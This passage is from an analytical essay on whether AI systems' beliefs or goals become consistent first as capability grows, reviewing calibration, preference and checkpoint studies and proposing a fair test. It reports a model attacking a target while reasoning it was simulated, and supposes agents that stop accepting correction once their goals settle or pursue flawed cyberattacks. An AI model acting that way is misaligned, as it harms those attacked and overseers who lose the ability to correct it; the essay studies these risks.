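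The method also fails if the model doesn't believe the prompt. AISI told Mythos 5 that its target was real, and the model still reasoned as if the target were simulated. A better test would start many copies from the same point in the transcript and independently vary whether the evidence indicates a real target and whether the model has a legitimate way to finish the task. If only the evidence changed the attack rate, the model's beliefs would more likely be the cause. If the attacks stopped whenever the model had a legitimate way to finish, its drive to finish would more likely be the cause. If the model called the same target simulated more often when attacking it was the only way to finish, its goal would be distorting its belief.

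## Which incoherence capability gains would erode first

As an AI system becomes more capable, its beliefs or its goals could become consistent first, or both could improve together. Each could also become consistent only in the areas tested by tasks and training.

### Beliefs first

The main argument that beliefs would become consistent first is that an agent gets more frequent and more specific feedback on its beliefs than on its goals. It also needs accurate beliefs about itself before it can sort out its goals by reflection.

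Suppose the hospital scheduler believes that it ranks patients by urgency, but forceful referral letters also sway it. It notices that two of its rankings conflict and adopts the rule "urgency first". Its rankings don't change, because it already thought it was following that rule. To repair the conflict, it would have to know what actually drives its choices and predict how changing its instructions or weights would affect them.

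Language models often lack the self-knowledge this requires. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 Python tasks before attempting it. Every model was overconfident. Most predicted better than chance which tasks they would solve, but newer and larger models were generally no better at this, except in Anthropic's Claude family. On longer programming tasks, the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. The newest models in the study were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current models may have better self-knowledge. But if self-knowledge lags behind general capability, accurate beliefs about the world won't quickly lead to consistent goals.

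The self-knowledge an AI needs to repair its goals may be easier to acquire than the kind it needs to repair its beliefs. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026) describes models that researchers trained to predict their own accuracy. The models first learned to track how consistent their answers were, and this ability carried over to new questions. They learned to predict their true accuracy only on the training questions. Consistency is a poor guide to facts, because a model can give the same wrong answer every time. But an agent's goals have no outside answer to match, so knowing whether it would choose the same way again is a large part of what it needs to repair them. It would still have to compare its choices across different options, which this training did not cover.

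Even if reflection requires self-knowledge, it doesn't require consistent beliefs about everything else. A scheduling AI could understand its own priorities well and still hold conflicting beliefs about drug interactions. Trainers can also remove a conflict between a model's goals even if the model doesn't understand the conflict.

### Goals first

A system can have a consistent goal from the start if its designers write one in. For example, a chess program that ranks moves by its estimated chance of winning has a consistent goal before training, even if its estimates are terrible. Training improves the estimates without changing the goal. A few aims also seem easier to reconcile than many beliefs, since ten aims form only 45 pairs that could conflict, while 10,000 beliefs form about 50 million.

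However, this comparison makes goals look easier to keep consistent than they are. Nobody writes a single goal into a language model, and researchers measure its goals by how it ranks outcomes. Even the 500 outcomes that Mazeika and colleagues used form 124,750 pairs. Ten aims would rank those outcomes consistently only if the trade-offs between the aims were fixed.

Barkan and colleagues did find models that chose consistently despite inaccurate beliefs about their own abilities. They offered each model a series of nine contracts, each paying $1 for solving a programming task and costing $1 for failing. Each model had a 50 percent chance of being able to solve any given task. The models accepted and declined contracts roughly as an expected utility maximizer would, given their own estimates of success. But those estimates were too high, so the models accepted too many contracts, and no model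 lost all its overconfidence after seeing its failures. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to decline about half the contracts and earned more, mainly because it became more cautious, since it barely improved at predicting which tasks it could solve.

*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) describes an older result that fits this pattern. In 2023, Chen and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to divide budgets between two goods, and its choices were almost perfectly consistent, more so than people's in comparable experiments. But in 2025, Wen found that giving a model a role such as "biotechnology expert" made its choices substantially less consistent.

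These tests make consistency fairly easy. A model can be consistent about contracts by accepting whenever its confidence is high enough, and with only two goods to choose between, it has few ways to contradict itself. The contract test also gave the models their goal, so it doesn't show whether the aims they acquired in training are consistent with one another. Overconfidence is an error of accuracy, and an overconfident model's beliefs can still be consistent.

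### Both together

Long tasks may require consistency in both beliefs and goals. By Lucassen and colleagues' standard for good planning, an agent reconsiders part of its plan only when doing so would change its next step. An agent that reconsiders sooner wastes time working out the same step again, while one that reconsiders later wastes work on a plan it will abandon.

An agent could meet this standard by brute force, replanning from every level whenever it learned something new. Suppose an agent building a booking system for a clinic learns that the clinic closes at weekends. It can fix whatever depended on its old belief by replanning the timetable. If it also replans from a higher level, it might discover that it has been trying both to shorten waits and to cut costs without deciding which matters more.

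Constant replanning would take a lot of time and computation, and Lucassen and colleagues expect real agents only to approximate it. It also would not reconcile aims that never appear in the same plan. In a simple test of adapting to new information, models chose repeatedly among three options with random payouts that averaged 50, 100 and 150. GPT-3.5-turbo did worst, but no version of GPT-4 was consistently best, so the test showed no clear trend with capability beyond the step from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-4.

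More recent work does find that stronger models connect their beliefs to their choices better. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) tested whether a model's stated probability of a disease captured all the relevant information behind its decisions. It often didn't, but the failures were small for the strongest models. Smolin and Wilder similarly found that a single degree of belief predicts a capable model's decisions well. These results are some evidence that beliefs and goals become consistent together within a single decision. They are weaker evidence about a model's goals as a whole, because a model could have clear beliefs but different priorities in each task.

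### Consistent only where tested

Capability gains may instead make a model consistent on some topics but not others. When Ajayi and colleagues turned on GPT-5.4's reasoning, its pass rate on outcomes about life and species rose from 56 to 90 percent, but on religion it rose only from 7 to 10 percent. They think reasoning mostly reveals order already present in a model's preferences rather than creating it. The contrast rests on only four ladders about life and species and one about religion. Potash found similar unevenness in beliefs, where the conflicts that persisted were specific to particular items.

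More capable systems take on broader work, which could join these pockets together. An assistant that plans a family's holiday, arranges care for a grandparent and manages the budget has to reconcile aims that three separate tools could pursue independently. But broader work also gives a system new beliefs and aims, and new conflicts among them. The outcome depends on whether the system's tasks expose conflicts faster than learning creates them.

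*LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* argues that any system that works by predicting the next word will always have some incoherent probabilities and some intransitive preferences. Even if that is right, one kind of conflict could still shrink faster than the other, and too few conflicts might remain to matter in practice.

### A toy model

A simple calculation shows how easily the order can change. Its numbers are an illustration, not an estimate for any real system.

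Suppose a system starts with 100 conflicts among its beliefs and 100 among its goals. Each task exposes and repairs 5 percent of the remaining belief conflicts and 0.5 percent of the remaining goal conflicts. After t tasks there are

100 × 0.95ᵗ belief conflicts and 100 × 0.995ᵗ goal conflicts.

After 50 tasks, about 8 belief conflicts and 78 goal conflicts remain. Suppose the system then starts to reflect, which removes another 10 percent of the remaining goal conflicts with each task. The table shows how many conflicts are left after 20 more tasks under different assumptions.

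| Assumption | Belief conflicts after 70 tasks | Goal conflicts after 70 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No reflection | 3 | 70 |
| Reflection from task 51 | 3 | 9 |
| Reflection, but no task ever tests half the belief conflicts | 51 | 9 |
| As above, and reflection reaches only half the goal conflicts | 51 | 39 |

Once half the belief conflicts go untested, the order reverses, and the AI's goals become consistent before its beliefs. This happens even though the system still repairs the other half quickly, because the untested conflicts remain.

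New conflicts could have a similar effect. If every task also created one new belief conflict, the number would level off at 20, because repairing 5 percent of 20 conflicts removes one per task. After 70 tasks there would be about 22 belief conflicts, again more than the 9 goal conflicts.

If there were no untested or new conflicts, reflection would still eventually overtake the correction of beliefs, because it removes conflicts at a higher rate. This would take about 90 tasks, and by then only about one conflict of each kind would remain, so the order would hardly matter.

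In the model, all conflicts are equally serious and repairs never fail. In practice, one conflict about whether to obey an operator could matter more than fifty about drug names. The rates would also depend on what was making the system more capable.

### How the source of capability changes the answer

More pretraining mostly means more predictions to correct, which favours consistent beliefs but may leave preferences disorderly. Ajayi and colleagues tested a version of GLM-4.5 with only pretraining, and it kept all seven steps of a ladder in order in 10.1 percent of cases. The finished model did so in 79.5 percent of cases without reasoning.

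That gap probably exaggerates what later training does. The researchers took the pretrained model's preferences from its word probabilities, which almost never tie, so even a tiny dip between two steps counts as a failure. They estimated each of the finished model's win rates from 20 choices, so two steps could tie, which counts as a pass. On a looser test for an overall trend, the pretrained model did slightly better, showing a clear trend in 87.4 percent of cases against the finished model's 79.1 percent.

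*Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (2025) even found the opposite pattern. It tested ten versions of Llama 2 and 3, whose choices were mostly transitive, and only the chat versions violated transitivity. This may be because a model that chooses almost at random has no preferences firm enough to form a clear cycle.

Later training may mainly determine how strongly a model's existing evaluations affect its choices. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) examined four checkpoints (saved versions) of the open model OLMo-2-32B. The internal activity pattern that the paper links to valence, or how good or bad a state is, hardly changed after pretraining. But its effect on the model's choices grew markedly when developers trained the model on pairs of better and worse answers. Every checkpoint processed transcripts from the final version, so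 some of the growth could be because that text was more familiar to later checkpoints.

Longer reasoning can help with either kind of conflict if it brings the conflicting items together. Andrews reports that Tak and colleagues (2026) found many violations of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, but substantially fewer in models that used additional reasoning tokens. Reasoning doesn't always help, though. *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026) tested whether models would stick to an unstated target during games such as number guessing, and all of them drifted. The paper suggests that reasoning may make such hidden aims less stable in simple games, even when it makes the visible answers more consistent. A model that hasn't written its number down may have no record of it, so the drift could be a failure of memory more than of goals.

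Reinforcement learning on long tasks is the training most likely to produce stable goals alongside beliefs that are only partly consistent. It rewards an agent for pursuing one goal until the task is done, but penalizes false beliefs only when they interfere with the task. Nakkiran and colleagues expect training on text prediction to produce calibration, but their theory gives no reason to expect it from reinforcement learning.

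Self-modification could speed up the repair of both beliefs and goals. An AI that chose its successor's training data could correct false beliefs and settle conflicting goals in a single training run. Self-modification would also depend most heavily on self-knowledge, because an AI's mistaken view of its own goals would shape its successor's goals.

### The stages in between

If beliefs become consistent first, systems will for a time understand the world well but have unsettled goals. Such an agent might run a hospital's bookings competently for weeks, putting urgency first in one ward and cost first in another, then swap those priorities after someone rewords its instructions. It would know the relevant facts throughout. Its failures would be hard to predict because its past choices would be a poor guide to later ones.

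Hägele and colleagues give a reason to find this stage reassuring. An agent that can't hold on to one aim is less likely to pursue a harmful one for long, and its failures should look more like accidents. They argue that steady pursuit of a goal is hard to produce, because only a vanishingly small share of all possible systems optimize any fixed objective. They expect it to get harder as models gain a wider range of actions. But systems that do arithmetic correctly are also a vanishingly small share, and training can still produce them, so the difficulty depends on how strongly training favours steady pursuit.

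Others find the same stage dangerous because the system's goals would settle after it had become capable. Lucassen and colleagues warn that better planning could lead an agent to drop a broad aim. Its behaviour might then change suddenly, and the developers would have run their earlier tests before its goals changed.

Lucassen and colleagues also suggest two interpretations of GPT-4 having fewer preference cycles than GPT-3.5-turbo. Stronger models may be approaching a stable set of preferences that includes letting people correct them. Alternatively, models may accept correction only while some of their preferences conflict, and stop once nearly all the conflicts are gone. Both models followed instructions and neither seemed to resist shutdown, so their behaviour couldn't show which interpretation was right.

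The reassuring and worrying arguments partly concern different times. Unsettled goals may make a long, harmful plan unlikely today, but they don't determine what goals the system will have next year. They also don't rule out serious harm in the meantime, since an attack on a software project can take much less time than a lasting change of goals.

If goals settle first, an agent will pursue the same ends in every context but still misjudge facts or its own abilities. If its goals are the ones its designers intended, this is fairly good, because the agent has its own reasons to welcome better information. If they aren't, its mistakes might protect people for a while. Barkan and colleagues point out that a failed step in a cyberattack can lead to detection, so an agent that overrates its chances is easier to catch. They also warn that calibration could improve quickly. Each corrected belief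 would then make the agent better at pursuing the wrong goal. Even before that, an overconfident agent could do a lot of damage in an attempt that was bound to fail.

If beliefs and goals become consistent only where something tests them, failures will be most common in unfamiliar combinations of tasks. An AI scheduler with a perfect record in each of two hospital wards might fail the first time it had to divide staff between them. Even a long record of scheduling the wards separately would be weak evidence that it could do this.

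### A fair test

To find out which order holds, researchers would have to measure both kinds of coherence in the same model at successive points in its training. Andrews offers most of the tools. He measures incoherence in beliefs by the largest profit a Dutch book could guarantee. For preferences, he has a model spend budgets at changing prices and checks whether any utility function could explain its purchases.

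Suppose a model that always wants more of both goods has $12 to spend each day.

| Day | Price of an apple | Price of a loaf | Purchase | Cost of the other day's purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | $1 | $2 | 2 apples, 5 loaves | $9 |
| Tuesday | $2 | $1 | 5 apples, 2 loaves | $9 |

On Monday the model could have afforded Tuesday's basket with $3 left over, so its choice implies that it prefers Monday's basket, but its choice on Tuesday implies the reverse. A trader who bought each basket on the day it was cheap and sold it to the model on the other day would pay $18 and receive $24, a profit of 25 percent of what the model spent. Andrews leans towards a related measure, the share by which the budgets would have to shrink for the contradiction to disappear. That share is also 25 percent here, but unlike the trader's profit, it doesn't jump when a purchase changes slightly.

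Both measures are shares of the money at stake, but they can't be compared directly, because either can rise when the questions have more links between them. Researchers could correct for this by dividing each loss by what random answers to the same questions would lose. If a model lost 2 cents per dollar on belief questions where random answers lost 20, its score would be 10 percent. If it lost 5 cents per dollar on purchases where random answers lost 25, its score would be 20 percent, so its beliefs would be more coherent than its purchases. Researchers would also have to check that the answers were informative, since a model can avoid conflicts by committing to very little.

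The preference questions should involve outcomes that are certain or have stated odds. Otherwise, as *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) points out, the same choice can fit different preferences, depending on the probabilities the model assigns. Researchers could then add a joint test that Andrews describes, in which a model divides money among claims that pay out in different circumstances, such as rain or no rain. The model passes if one set of probabilities and one utility function could explain all its choices. It could fail by preferring known odds to unknown ones, which some people consider reasonable. Andrews wrote in August 2026 that nobody appeared to have run such a test on a language model.

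Every checkpoint, including those from pretraining, would need the same answer format to avoid the problem with the GLM-4.5 comparison. Testing many checkpoints is feasible. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) tested 85 checkpoints of OLMo-3 7B for one behaviour, giving way to a user's opinion. Through the second stage of pretraining, the pattern of questions on which the model gave way correlated at most 0.15 with the pattern at the end of pretraining. The correlation rose to 0.65 during the third stage. Testing only a few widely spaced checkpoints could easily have missed when this change happened.

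A single training run can't show which stage caused a change, because each stage starts from the model that earlier stages produced. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) therefore trains three base models along five paths and tests them on questions that the training covered and questions that it didn't. A fair test of coherence should also compare several training paths and use both kinds of questions.

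None of these studies tracks the coherence of both beliefs and goals through training, though together they have tried most of the parts of such a study. If incoherence scores for beliefs fell during pretraining and those for goals fell only later, whatever path the later training took, that would be good evidence that beliefs become consistent first. If the scores for goals fell early while those for beliefs stayed high, goals would have come first. If both fell only on questions like those in training, there would be little reason to expect more training of the same kind to make either consistent on other questions.
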